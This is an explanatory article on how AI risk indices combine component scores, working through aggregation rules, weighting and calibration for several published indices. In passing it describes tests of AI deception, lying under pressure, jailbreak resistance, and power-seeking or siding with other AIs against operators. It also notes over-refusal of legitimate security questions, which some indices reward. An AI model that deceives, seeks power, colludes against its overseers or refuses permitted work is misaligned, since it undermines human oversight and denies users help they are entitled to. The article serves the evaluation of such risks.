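# Aggregate and component scores of AI system risk

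## What is the difference between an aggregate risk score and component scores?

AI risk scores are numbers or grades that express how much harm an artificial intelligence system might do. Developers and independent testers publish them, and buyers, journalists and regulators read them. A component score measures one dimension of risk, such as cyber offence (skill at attacking computer systems) or deception. An aggregate score combines several component scores into one number or grade, using a formula called the aggregation rule. A risk profile is the full set of one system's component scores, listed separately.

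*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) describes a public dashboard that shows both an overall score and separate scores for four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence, loss of human control, and manipulation of the public. Higher scores mean safer AI models. Two companies, xAI and Z.ai, have almost the same overall score, at 59.6 and 59.3 out of 100, and both get a C+. Their component scores differ more. xAI scores 71.2 on cyber offence, compared with 61.1 for Z.ai, while Z.ai leads on manipulation by 48.1 to 41.4. A reader who saw only the overall scores would miss these differences.

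### Models, systems and companies

An "AI risk score" can measure at least three different things. One is the model, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as a program that turns inputs into outputs such as predictions or text. Testers measure it by sending it prompts and grading the replies. Another is the deployed system, which consists of one or more models and the parts that make them usable, such as a chat window, tools, filters and access rules.

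The gap between the two is wide for agents, which are AI systems that take actions as well as answer questions. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a safety test for agents, treats safety as a property of a model working through a specific harness (the control software around it) in a specific environment, so a result may no longer hold if the harness changes. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) points out that most safety tests also leave out who is asking and why, although advice on fasting that suits a healthy adult can hurt someone with an eating disorder.

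Other scores grade companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades the documents in which AI developers explain how they will manage severe risks. One developer had published a formula that rates each hazard from 1 to 64 by multiplying likelihood, severity and observability. The assessors gave the developer 0% on how precisely it defined its method, because it never explained how it arrives at the numbers that go into the formula. This grade is useful information about the company, but it doesn't measure the danger of the company's models, which can be high even if the developer is careful or low even if it is careless. A total that mixes company grades with model tests is therefore hard to interpret.

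### Capability, propensity, safeguards and risk

Scores of models and systems also differ in whether they cover capability, propensity, or safeguards. Capability is what a system can do when it tries or when someone makes it try. Propensity is how readily it does harmful things in given conditions. Safeguards are measures inside or outside the model that block or limit harm, such as refusal training, output filters, or limits on who gets access.

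Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, note that more capability only ever helps on a task, whereas a propensity can do damage by being too strong or too weak. They give the example of a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth most on average ($15, against $10 and $5). A system that is too risk-averse takes the $10, and one that is too risk-seeking gambles on the $500. They therefore model success as a hill-shaped curve with the ideal range of the propensity at the top, which they build by multiplying a rising S-shaped curve by a falling one. This complicates the design of a risk scale, because the safe region of a raw propensity score may be in the middle.

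They also tested whether it is useful to measure both capability and propensity. Across six families of language models, the two together predicted behaviour on tasks better than either did alone. The researchers studied mild propensities, such as a preference for red over blue or for company over solitude, and deliberately pushed the models towards one extreme or the other. The result plausibly carries over to deception or sabotage, but the experiment did not test that.

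Bengio and colleagues say that humans could lose control of an AI system only if three conditions hold together: the system has the capabilities to undermine control, it has a propensity to use them that way, and people deploy it somewhere that gives it the opportunity. Opportunity depends on how critical the surrounding infrastructure is, what the system can reach, and what it has permission to do. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also holds that nobody can judge how likely a capability is to cause harm without assessing the propensity to use it. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to consider propensities and the access a model gets as well as its capabilities, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. In practice, however, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*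 (2025) finds that developers commonly use capability as a stand-in for risk.

A component score is a stand-in for risk because risk, as safety engineers use the term, means the likelihood of harm together with its severity. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) adopts a scheme that Kaplan and Garrick published in 1981, in which an analyst describes a scenario and estimates its likelihood and consequences. A model that could help someone make a pathogen has a high capability score, but to estimate the risk, an analyst also needs to know how many people with bad intentions will try, how often the model refuses, how often the filter catches what the model does not refuse, whether those who get an answer can finish the laboratory work, and how many people would then fall ill. No single measurement supplies all of that. Even a very good safeguard score is incomplete,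 because the risk that remains after a filter stops 99% of requests depends on how capable the model is.

Even when every component figure is known, there is more than one way to combine them into an aggregate score. The EU's AI Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, and *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) shows how widely each term can be interpreted. Suppose a chatbot gives seriously harmful advice once in a million conversations and holds ten million conversations a year. The chance of such advice is negligible in any one conversation, but the chance that it occurs at least once during the year is above 99.99%. Both figures are correct, so a developer can use whichever suits it.

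Combining probability and severity is no easier. The obvious method, expected risk, multiplies the probability of each event by its severity and adds up the products. Gasiola and colleagues object that this can rate an extreme harm as minimal risk if its probability is tiny. They read the Act as putting severity first and probability second. So the dispute over aggregation begins with how to define risk, before anyone combines scores from different domains such as cyber and biology.

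### Two systems with the same average

Five aggregation rules cover most of what scorers do with a set of components:

- Sum: add the components.
- Weighted mean: multiply each component by a weight, add the results, and divide by the total of the weights.
- Geometric mean: multiply the *n* components together and take the *n*th root.
- Maximum: take the worst component (on a scale where high means safe, the minimum does this job).
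- Override rule: let any component past a set threshold decide the result, whatever the others show.

In an invented example, two systems have scores from 0 to 100 on four components, and a higher score means a more dangerous system.

| Component | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | 50 | 20 |
| Manipulation | 50 | 20 |
| Deception | 50 | 60 |
| Biological misuse | 50 | 100 |
| Mean | 50 | 50 |
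| Maximum | 50 | 100 |

The systems are equally risky when scored by an equally weighted mean, but B's maximum is twice A's and sits at the top of the scale. An override rule with a threshold of 90 would fail B and pass A. The means are equal because averaging allows compensation, in which a good result on one component offsets a bad one on another. Here, B's two scores of 20 offset its 60 and its 100. Whether compensation is acceptable depends on what the components measure. It looks wrong in this example because low skill at hacking does not make a biological weapon less deadly. It would look reasonable if the four rows were noisy tests of the same ability.

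A similar problem occurs in intensive care, where the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), a standard score, adds up points for six organ systems. Pölkki, Pekkarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Association of Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) components with mortality*, studied 63,756 patients in Finland. Among those with comparable totals below 12, patients with failing circulation died less often than patients with another failing organ. Comparable totals again went with unequal danger, though here the difference had more to do with which organ the points came from than with how unevenly they were spread.

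### How to tell whether a score is any good

The Finnish study could check the score because it had data on deaths. Two properties matter in such a check, and a score can have one without the other.

Discrimination is how well a score ranks cases with the bad outcome above cases without it. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen case with the bad outcome scored higher than a randomly chosen case without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. Suppose three AI systems that later caused an incident had risk scores of 80, 70 and 40, and two that caused none had scores of 50 and 30. There are six ways to pair a system that caused an incident with one that didn't. The system that caused the incident scored higher in every pair except 40 and 50, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

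Calibration is agreement between predicted and observed frequencies. If a forecaster gives each of 100 systems a 10% chance of an incident within a year, and about ten of them have one, the forecasts are well calibrated. If thirty have one, the forecasts were far too low. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) applies calibration to AI agents' confidence in their own work. An agent should succeed on 80% of the tasks for which it claims 80% confidence. Under a second criterion in the paper, it should also be more confident when it succeeds than when it fails.

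Calibration and AUROC measure different things. Halving every forecast leaves the AUROC unchanged because the cases stay in the same order, but forecasts that were calibrated are now half what they should be. Conversely, a forecaster who gives every system the average incident rate gets the overall frequency right but cannot tell systems apart, so the AUROC is 0.5 (a tie counts as half).

Scores on a scale like the one for A and B can discriminate between higher-risk and lower-risk systems, but a score of 50 does not mean a 50% probability of harm. Nobody can check the scores' calibration until someone has worked out what probability of harm each score corresponds to.

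### The case for each form

The simplest argument for an aggregate score is that people can use it. Someone comparing thirty systems on ten components has 300 numbers to consider and will probably weigh them by instinct, which is itself an undisclosed way of aggregating them. When Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 volunteers about their dashboard, 20 said they understood what a score represented, but only 10 said they understood what it did *not* represent. The sample is tiny and the volunteers were judging their own understanding, but it is plausible that people find a score easy to read and also read too much into it.

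An aggregate can also average out noise. If four tests measure the same trait, each with an independent error of about 10 points, the error of their mean is about 5 points. But if cyber offence and deception have little to do with each other, the mean of their scores is precise but may not measure any real trait.

Component scores also allow cherry-picking. The maker of system B could truthfully advertise that its product has less than half of A's cyber risk and not mention biological risk. A fixed formula that counts every component prevents this, but whoever writes the formula may be tempted to skew it. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking" by companies that get to choose how to calculate their own risk.

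Defenders of component scores reply that an aggregate discards information people need in order to act. B's engineers can't tell from its mean of 50 what to fix. From its component scores, they can see that they should work on biology, where they might add a filter, restrict access or remove dangerous material from the training data. None of those steps would do much about deception. Averages also hide rare disasters. Rabanser and colleagues publish an overall reliability score for agents, a plain mean of consistency, predictability and robustness, but they leave safety out because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does something catastrophic the other 1% would still look good in an average.

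The two camps may disagree partly because they have different decisions in mind. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, writes about software that reads invoices and bank statements, where one misplaced decimal point can matter more than a page of spelling errors. He proves that a weighted mean can rank a system higher even though it fails on a critical dimension, and concludes that such a score may be used to rank systems but not to decide whether one is acceptable. For example, if system B's cyber score fell from 20 to 10, its mean would drop to 47.5 and it would rank as safer than system A, even though its biological score would still be 100. A government office that tracks the average risk of dozens of systems from year to year could accept that result, but an official deciding whether B can go on sale could not.

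## How do existing AI risk scores combine their components?

Most published AI risk scores are some kind of average. They differ in what they grade and who chose the weights, and these choices determine which problems a reader can still see in the total. The Risk Index published in late 2025 in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* ranks AI models. The Systemic Risk Index, a dashboard from Emmerson and colleagues hosted by EuroSafeAI, also grades models. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies, as does *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the non-profit SaferAI. *CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) scores types of failure in a particular setting, such as leaks of personal data from a public chatbot.

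In the table, a benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks.

| Score | What it grades | Components | Aggregation rule | Source of the weights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | Models | 6 tests | Plain mean | Equal for every test | 0–100, lower is safer |
| Emmerson and colleagues | Models and their makers | 19 benchmarks in 4 categories | Mean of the category scores | Equal for every category | 0–100, higher is safer, plus a letter |
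| Future of Life Institute | Companies | 37 indicators in 6 domains | Mean of the domain scores | Each reviewer's judgement within a domain, equal across domains | 0–4.3, higher is safer, plus a letter |
| *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* | Companies' safety documents | 65 criteria in 4 dimensions | Weighted means inside weighted means | The researchers' judgement | 0–100%, higher is better |
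| Muhammad and colleagues | Failure types in a setting | Likelihood, impact and 5 modifiers | Weighted sum | The researchers' defaults, which users can change | 0–1, higher is riskier |

### Scores for models

The Center for AI Safety runs its tests itself, so every model faces the same questions. At launch the Risk Index had six of them:

- The refusal set of the Virology Capabilities Test measures how useful a model is on biology questions whose answers could help or harm people.
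- Agent Red Teaming measures how well a model withstands jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get round its refusals.
- A miscalibration score from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, compares the model's stated confidence with its accuracy.
- MASK measures how easily pressure gets a model to state something it knows to be false.
- Machiavelli looks for deception and exploitation in text-based scenarios.
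- TextQuests Harm measures how likely a model is to take harmful actions on purpose in text adventure games.

The index is the unweighted mean of its six component scores, and a lower score is safer. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest score at launch, 33.6, and Gemini 3 Pro ranked ninth.

Two of the tests in the Risk Index are mostly about safeguards, three are about propensity, and the one on overconfidence measures a kind of unreliability that most people wouldn't call dangerous in itself. None covers cyber offence. General capability is scored on separate text and vision leaderboards and doesn't count towards the Risk Index, so a weak model and a strong one that are equally prone to deceive would get similar marks for deception.

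The index weights its six tests equally, so a six-point change on any one test moves it by one point. Suppose an update makes a model answer virology questions that it used to refuse, and its score on that test rises from 10 to 70. The index rises by 10 points. If the same update cuts the model's overconfidence on exam questions from 80 to 20, the index returns to its earlier value, although the model is now more useful to people who would misuse biology. The launch announcement gives no argument for equal weights and doesn't compare the index with real incidents.

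Emmerson and colleagues used more steps to get from test results to a total score. They sorted 19 public benchmarks into the four categories of the EU's Code of Practice, using an existing catalogue of AI harms. They then removed near-duplicate questions and capped the number from any one benchmark. They tested 18 models on the remaining 1,188 questions.

Public benchmark questions may have appeared in models' training data, so the score uses only answers to altered versions. Some versions paraphrase the request, put it in a new frame ("list the steps for..."), switch between formal and casual language, or ask the model to reconsider its answer. Another places the request in an invented workplace, with a job description for the model, supporting documents and some pressure to complete the task. The dashboard can show either the average over these conditions or each item's worst result.

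The totals for xAI and Z.ai in the previous section, 59.6 and 59.3, almost certainly come from the worst-case view. xAI's two models have worst-case scores of 59.3 and 61.9 but averages of 77.4 and 81.3, so a company total of 59.6 fits only the worst-case scores. Readers can also use a slider to include a model's general capability in the score. The result is the weighted geometric mean *s*^(1−*w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*, where *s* is the safety score, *c* the capability score and *w* the slider's setting.

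The arithmetic of the published figures shows how the layers fit together. xAI's four category scores are 65.4, 71.2, 60.2 and 41.4, and their plain mean is 59.55. Each category score is in turn the plain mean of the benchmarks that count towards it. This looks even-handed, but the categories contain very different numbers of benchmarks:

| Category | Benchmarks that count | Share of the total for each one |
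|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 1 | 25% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 2 | 12.5% |
| Cyber offence | 3 | 8.3% |
| Harmful manipulation | 11 | 2.3% |

The loss-of-control score comes entirely from one set of forced-choice questions about whether a model wants power, resources or survival, and whether it would side with other AI systems against the people running it. That questionnaire counts eleven times as much as a test of whether the model will agree to persuade people for an unethical purpose. Weighting the categories equally is easy to defend if the four dangers matter equally, but it gives each test more weight when its category has fewer tests. A model's answers about its own wishes are not obviously the strongest evidence in the set.

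Google's weapons score shows how much information the first averaging step can hide. Google scores 97.2 out of 100 on direct requests to carry out chemical or biological harm, but 24.6 on requests for help specific enough to be of practical use. The mean is 60.9, which the dashboard presents as a B−. Averaging that with the scores for three other categories gives 50.9, a C. Neither grade shows that Google's models resist crude requests but often comply with detailed ones, which is probably what a biosecurity official would most want to know. The dashboard still shows the two separate scores to readers who open the row.

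Some benchmarks appear on the dashboard but don't count towards any grade. One consists of multiple-choice questions about making weapons, with the scoring reversed so that correct answers lower the score. All nine companies score below 10 out of 100 on it, which means their models answer most of the questions correctly. Emmerson and colleagues treat it as a diagnostic because they judge that it doesn't reflect the risk they want to measure. Counting it would have lowered Anthropic's weapons score from 85.7 to 59.8. Leaving it out is reasonable for an index of how models behave, but it means that a model with an A− for weapons has extensive knowledge of how to make them and usually declines to share it.

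Another ungraded test consists of legitimate security questions and counts refusals as failures. Anthropic scores lowest on it, at 54.6, and Mistral highest, at 98.8. Anthropic ranks first overall and Mistral last, and the seven companies in between are also in nearly opposite orders on the two lists. The researchers point out that a model that refused to write any code would look perfectly safe on cyber offence. The pattern suggests that the total, which includes no penalty for refusing legitimate questions, partly rewards a general readiness to refuse.

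The manipulation category has a different problem, which is that its eleven tests range widely, from requests for propaganda to whether a model names autocrats when asked for a country's role models. One test gives a model the same human-rights dilemmas twice, telling it first to defend individual liberty and then to defend state authority. A wide gap between the answers counts as failure. xAI scores 0.2 on this test and Z.ai scores 31.4, and that difference accounts for 2.8 of the 6.7 points between them on manipulation. It is debatable whether a model that argues the side it was told to argue is manipulating anybody.

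Emmerson and colleagues acknowledge that experts may disagree about which benchmarks belong under which risk. Their checks cover the graders, the rewritten questions and the dashboard's readers, but none of these checks compares scores with later harm.

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform gives each model a capability score and a safety score in each of four domains (cyber offence, biology, chemistry and loss of control), then combines the two into a Risk Index for that domain. Combining them within a domain makes more sense than combining them across domains, because a model's refusals of biology requests limit the harm from its knowledge of biology but not from its skill at hacking.

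The platform also picks out models without combining the two scores. It lists every model for which no other model is both more capable and less safe. For example, three hypothetical models might have capability and safety scores of 80 and 70, 60 and 40, and 50 and 60. The list excludes the third because the second is more capable and less safe. It includes both the first and second because the first is more capable but also safer. This method needs no weights to set how many points of safety make up for a point of capability, but it doesn't show which of the two remaining models is worse.

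### Scores for companies

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, scored nine companies in its summer 2026 edition. A company's overall score is the mean of its scores in six domains, and each domain score is the mean of the grades given by outside experts. Seven experts graded every company, each in the domains within their field. Their letter grades convert to numbers as in American universities, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. The experts read evidence that the institute's staff had collected up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and from a questionnaire that five of the companies returned.

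Reviewers decide for themselves how much weight to give each indicator within a domain. In the domain "Current Harms", for example, one reviewer might mark a company down heavily for its military contracts while another cares more about its results on safety benchmarks. One advantage is that an expert can respond to a serious problem that a formula would have given little weight. But the Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't recover the weights or see how far the reviewers disagreed. The Institute notes the tension between leaving experts free to weigh the evidence and keeping the grades consistent.

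The domains are weighted equally, but the number of indicators in each again varies. Information Sharing has ten, while Governance and Accountability has four. The ten include whether a company filled in the Institute's own questionnaire and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Both may reflect a company's attitude, but they count toward the same mean as the quality of its plans for controlling very advanced AI.

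Anthropic has the best overall score, 2.66, which is a C+. Its domain grades run from a D+ to a B+:

| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Z.ai | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | C+ | C+ | F | D− |
| Current Harms | B− | C | C− | F |
| Safety Frameworks | B− | C+ | D− | D |
| Existential Safety | D+ | D+ | F | F |
| Governance and Accountability | B | C | F | F |
| Information Sharing | B+ | B− | D | D |
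| Overall score | 2.66 | 2.28 | 0.88 | 0.65 |

The D+ is for Existential Safety, which covers a company's strategy for AI that could match or exceed human abilities. A reader mainly concerned with this danger would judge Anthropic's record very differently from one who wants to know whether the company publishes its documentation. Its good marks for openness offset the poor one for preparedness, giving it a C+ overall. Z.ai and xAI also have different weaknesses. xAI has better grades for risk assessment and its safety framework, but it fails on current harms, where Z.ai gets a C−.

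Converting the overall score to a letter loses a little more information. Each letter begins at its numerical value. A C+ begins at 2.3, so OpenAI's 2.28 is a C. OpenAI had a C+ in the previous edition, and the scorecard shows the change as a drop. If one of four reviewers in a domain raised OpenAI's grade by a full letter, its overall score would rise by 1 ÷ (4 × 6), or about 0.04, which would be enough to restore the C+.

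This index has two limits that a different formula would not fix. The Institute relies mainly on what companies disclose, so it has trouble distinguishing a company that does little about safety from one that discloses little about what it does. The grades can also reflect regulation in a company's country as much as the company's own conduct. The Institute says the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, none of which has published a safety framework, largely reflect Chinese regulation.

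SaferAI's researchers use narrower evidence. They read only the safety frameworks of twelve developers and score each framework on 65 criteria. The possible scores on each criterion are 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100%. The steps are smaller at the ends because the researchers think distinguishing no mention from a passing mention matters more than making fine distinctions in the middle.

Unlike the Future of Life Institute, they publish every weight. The four dimensions (identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process) each count for 25% of the total. Each dimension divides into topics with their own percentages, and many topics divide again. A single criterion's share of the total is the product of the percentages above it.

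| Criterion | Weights at each level | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| The framework covers the main known risks | 25% × 40% × 50% | 5% |
| The company will halt development if its controls fall short | 25% × 65% × 20% | 3.25% |
| Management has a dedicated risk committee | 25% × 25% × 25% | 1.56% |
| The company promises not to interfere with evaluation findings | 25% × 50% × 10% × 15% | 0.19% |

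A criterion's share of the total score is hard to guess from the weights at any one level. All twelve companies score zero on the promise not to interfere with findings, which lowers each company's total by less than a fifth of a percentage point. The promise might deserve more weight, because the rest of a company's safety process depends on the results of its evaluations. A policy of halting development counts for less than a good list of risks, although some people would regard such a policy as the whole point of a safety framework. The researchers adapted the criteria from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, but they set the weights by their own view of what matters for managing risk.

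In a few places the researchers depart from averaging. The score for measures that keep a model secure is normally a weighted mean, with 60% for how precisely the framework defines the measures and 40% for proof that they are sufficient. If the company's score for outside verification is higher than that mean, the verification score is used instead. Here a good result can make up for a bad one, but only where either route leads to the same protection. This is more careful than adding everything up, because someone must decide, case by case, which things can substitute for each other.

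The overall scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI is one point behind Anthropic at 33%, but these totals don't show that the two frameworks have different strengths. OpenAI's scores higher on identifying and analysing risks, while Anthropic's scores higher on treatment and much higher on governance (49% to 35%). Within governance, Anthropic gets 75% for having an executive risk officer and 10% for having a committee that advises management on risk, while OpenAI gets 0% and 90%.

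The researchers also calculate that a hypothetical company matching the best result among the twelve on each criterion would score 54%, so impossible standards do not fully explain the low totals.

These scores measure what companies promise, so a company that sets a danger threshold far too high still gets credit for having one. xAI's framework committed the company to sharing evaluation results, but it then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report them. The researchers say they assume a link between better frameworks and lower risk, and they don't test it. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the third-placed framework, which belongs to the Abu Dhabi technology company G42. Anthropic's score of 34% is for its May 2025 policy, and the company issued a substantially different version in February 2026.

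The choice of evidence can matter as much as the formula. SaferAI rates Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, at 21% to 20%, while the Future of Life Institute rates Google DeepMind well above Meta, at 2.01 to 1.32. SaferAI's researchers had seen a similar gap in earlier company rankings, and they attribute it to what each score covers. Meta's framework has firmer wording on how it models threats, while Google DeepMind's often describes what the company *may* do. The other rankings also count research output and testing. Both results could be right, but an average of the two would not measure what either score measures.

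### Scores for types of failure

CORTEX borrows its approach from computer security, where analysts give each software flaw a severity score so that they know which to fix first. Muhammad and colleagues sorted more than 1,200 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public record of AI failures, into 29 groups. Examples are prompt injection, in which hostile text takes over a model's instructions, and discriminatory outcomes. Each group gets a likelihood *L* from 0 to 5, which depends on how many reports fell into it, and an impact *I* of up to 5. A curve then turns their product into a number between 0 and 1:

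*U* = 1 − *e*^(−*k* × *L* × *I*)

The constant *k* sets how steep the curve is, and the published scores correspond to *k* = 0.12. The result goes into a weighted sum with five modifiers that describe the setting:

Score = 0.35*U* + 0.15*C* + 0.15*G* + 0.10*T* + 0.10*E* + 0.15*R*

*C* stands for how sensitive the setting is (a service for children scores high), *G* for the level of regulation, *T* for technical exposure, *E* for the reach of the deployment, and *R* for the risk left after safeguards. All five lie between 0 and 1.

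For a general-purpose chatbot, the default modifiers are 0.70, 0.75, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.60. Once weighted, they add 0.4375 to the score of every failure. A failure with a likelihood of zero therefore still scores 0.438, and the worst possible combination, with *L* and *I* both at 5, scores only 0.770, so all 29 groups fall between those two scores.

The problem is that the score adds its modifiers when it should multiply by them. Likelihood times impact is zero if a failure can't happen, but with the modifiers added, the total can still be above zero. In the paper's default settings for facial recognition in public places, the modifiers alone contribute 0.595. A failure that never occurs in such a system therefore gets the same score as "reinforcement misalignment" (training has given the model the wrong objective) in a chatbot, where the likelihood is 1 and the impact is the maximum of 5.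 If the modifiers scaled *U* up or down instead, a failure with zero likelihood would always score zero.

The curve flattens as the product of likelihood and impact grows. *U* rises by 0.451 when the product goes from 0 to 5, but by only 0.041 when it goes from 20 to 25. Muhammad and colleagues want the curve to make dangerous combinations stand out, and they write that high-likelihood, high-impact cases escalate disproportionately, but the formula has the opposite effect.

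The regulation modifier, *G*, is harder to interpret because it seems to mix how much oversight a system needs with how much it has, and these ought to push the score in opposite directions. A system that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk gets a high *G*, which seems right, since the law singles out dangerous uses. But a company whose management of AI is documented and open to outside audit also gets a high *G*. Raising *G* from 0.75 to 0.95 adds 0.03 to the risk score, so better governance could make a developer's system look more dangerous.

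CORTEX also includes a simulation that draws each input at random from a range around its chosen value, 10,000 times by default, and reports the median and 90th-percentile results. This shows how much the score depends on the exact inputs, but not whether those inputs were right. If everybody has underestimated the likelihood of a rare failure, the simulation will vary that underestimate by 10% either way.

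The default weights count likelihood and impact most heavily, and the paper describes them as a balanced profile for public systems that aren't critical to safety. Organisations can set their own weights instead. This makes the score adaptable, but it also means two companies can publish different scores for the same system without either having made a mistake. An organisation can also score a chatbot without testing it, because likelihood comes from reports about the whole industry and the modifiers come from a table of system types.

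### Shared evidence and real harm

Some of these scores feed into others. The Future of Life Institute uses the Center for AI Safety's benchmarks as one of the nine indicators in its domain on current harms. Its domain on safety frameworks uses SaferAI's set of indicators and draws on SaferAI's evidence, although the Institute's own reviewers do the grading. So when a company does well on both the Institute's index and one of the others, part of the agreement may come from test results or documents that both scores use. Averaging the published scores to get a more reliable one would also count that evidence twice.

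Two of the scores use reports of actual harm as inputs. The Future of Life Institute includes an indicator for serious incidents and how companies responded, and CORTEX takes its likelihoods from incident reports. Testing either score against the same incidents would not be fair, because a score will tend to match events it already includes. A fair test would need incidents that happened after the scores were fixed.

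Even then, nine companies is a very small sample. If three of them had a serious incident in the following year, there would be only 18 pairs of companies to calculate the AUROC from, and reversing one pair would change it by almost 0.06. CORTEX has 29 groups of failures and a growing database, so its scores would be easier to check against next year's reports. But those scores already reflect how often people reported each failure in the past, so a good result might show only that the common failures had stayed common.

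## How much do scaling, weights and averaging rules change the result?

Most of the scores described so far have published weights or weight every component equally. But readers can't tell from a weight alone how much a component affects the ranking, because that also depends on how much systems differ on it. The direction of the scale and the averaging rule can also change the ranking, sometimes reversing it.

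### Stated and effective weights

Suppose an index is the plain mean of a cyber score and a deception score, and the two are uncorrelated across the systems being compared. The cyber scores have a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 20, and the deception scores have one of 5. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, and the variances of uncorrelated scores add up, so cyber and deception contribute to the index's variance in a ratio of 400 to 25, or 94% and 6%. Although each score has a stated weight of 50%, a system's rank depends almost entirely on its cyber score. To give both scores the same influence, the designer would have to weight cyber at 20% and deception at 80%.

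The same thing happens in the Systemic Risk Index, where each of the four categories has a stated weight of 25%. In Emmerson and colleagues' figures for nine companies, weapons scores range from 9.4 to 85.7, while manipulation scores range only from 26.7 to 59.8. Because the categories are correlated, a fair way to divide the variation in the overall score is by each category's covariance with it. By that measure, weapons account for 34% of the variation, cyber offence for 30%, loss of control for 22% and manipulation for 14%.

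CORTEX is an extreme case of stated weights differing from effective ones. Muhammad and colleagues put 65% of the weight on five modifiers that describe the setting. Within one setting, these are identical for all 29 types of failure, so likelihood and impact determine the order entirely, despite a stated weight of 35%. The modifiers also limit which labels a failure can get. A failure counts as "Critical" from 0.85 upwards and "Minimal" below 0.30, but the default scores for a chatbot can only fall between 0.438 and 0.770, so no chatbot failure can get either label under the defaults.

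*Ratings and rankings* (2011), a statistical study of composite indicators, argues that designers confuse weights with importance. They ask how important each component is and use the answers as weights, but in a weighted sum, weights set how much of one component makes up for a loss in another. With weights of 75% and 25%, a one-point gain on the first component offsets a three-point loss on the second. The study proposes a variance-based measure of each component's effective importance, then looks for weights that would produce the importance the designers wanted. In most cases no such weights exist, partly because a component positively correlated with the others can track the total closely even if its own weight is tiny.

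A common remedy is to rescale the components before averaging them. Min-max rescaling gives the lowest system on each component a 0 and the highest a 100. Z-scores subtract the component's average and divide by its standard deviation. Both methods bring the spreads closer together, but they can also magnify noise. If scores on deception range from 48 to 50, min-max rescaling turns that two-point difference, which may be measurement error, into a 100-point difference.

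Rescaling also makes each system's score depend on which other systems are in the comparison. In an invented example, model C has risks of 60 on deception and 20 on cyber offence, and model D has 40 and 35. Across all the models compared, deception runs from 0 to 100 and cyber from 0 to 50. Min-max rescaling leaves the deception scores unchanged and doubles the cyber scores to 40 and 70, so D looks riskier, with a mean of 55 against C's 50. Adding a new model that scores 100 on cyber returns the cyber scores to 20 and 35. C then looks riskier, with a mean of 40 against D's 37.5, although neither model has changed.

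### The direction of the scale

Whether 100 stands for perfectly safe or extremely dangerous makes a very large difference with a geometric mean but none with a plain mean, where reversing every component just reverses the total.

With a geometric mean, the ranking of two systems can depend on whether their components are scored for risk or for safety. The invented systems A and B again serve as an example. A has a risk of 50 on all four components, and B has risks of 20, 20, 60 and 100, so both have a plain mean of 50. B's geometric mean is (20 × 20 × 60 × 100)^(1/4), or 39.4, which is lower than A's 50 and makes B look safer. On a safety scale, where each score is 100 minus the risk, B's scores become 80, 80, 40 and 0. The zero makes B's geometric mean zero, the worst possible result, while A's is still 50.

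A geometric mean is especially sensitive to low values. On a safety scale, the low values are the dangerous components, so a system's worst weakness pulls its safety score down the most. On a risk scale, where higher scores mean more danger, the low values are the harmless components, and the system's greatest strength lowers its risk score the most. Somebody who chooses a geometric mean to stop good results from hiding a bad one will therefore get the opposite effect on a risk scale.

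The averaging rule and the direction of the scale can change the average of real scores just as much. Google's safety scores of 97.2 for crude weapons requests and 24.6 for detailed ones have a plain mean of 60.9 but a geometric mean of 48.9. If the index scored risk instead, by subtracting each safety score from 100, the results would be 2.8 and 75.4. Their geometric mean is 14.5, which is equivalent to a safety score of 85.5.

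A geometric mean is zero whenever any component is zero, whatever the system scores on the others. If a designer avoids this by raising B's zero to 1, a seemingly minor adjustment, B's score jumps from 0 to 22.5.

### Average and worst case

Each item in the Systemic Risk Index has five altered versions: four change the request and one simulates a deployment. The worst-case view takes the lowest of the five scores for each item, then averages those minima. A model that scores 100 on four versions and 0 on the fifth has a simple average of 80 for that item but a worst-case score of 0.

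Using worst-case scores instead of averages lowers the results of 18 models by between 14.8 points (Claude Sonnet 5) and 36.6 points (Llama 3.1 8B). Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B both average 72.4, but their worst-case scores are 35.8 and 50.3. On the dashboard's letter scale, both would get a B on average, but in the worst case Llama would get a D+ and Gemma a C. Llama's good answers seem to depend much more on how users phrase their requests, which varies widely.

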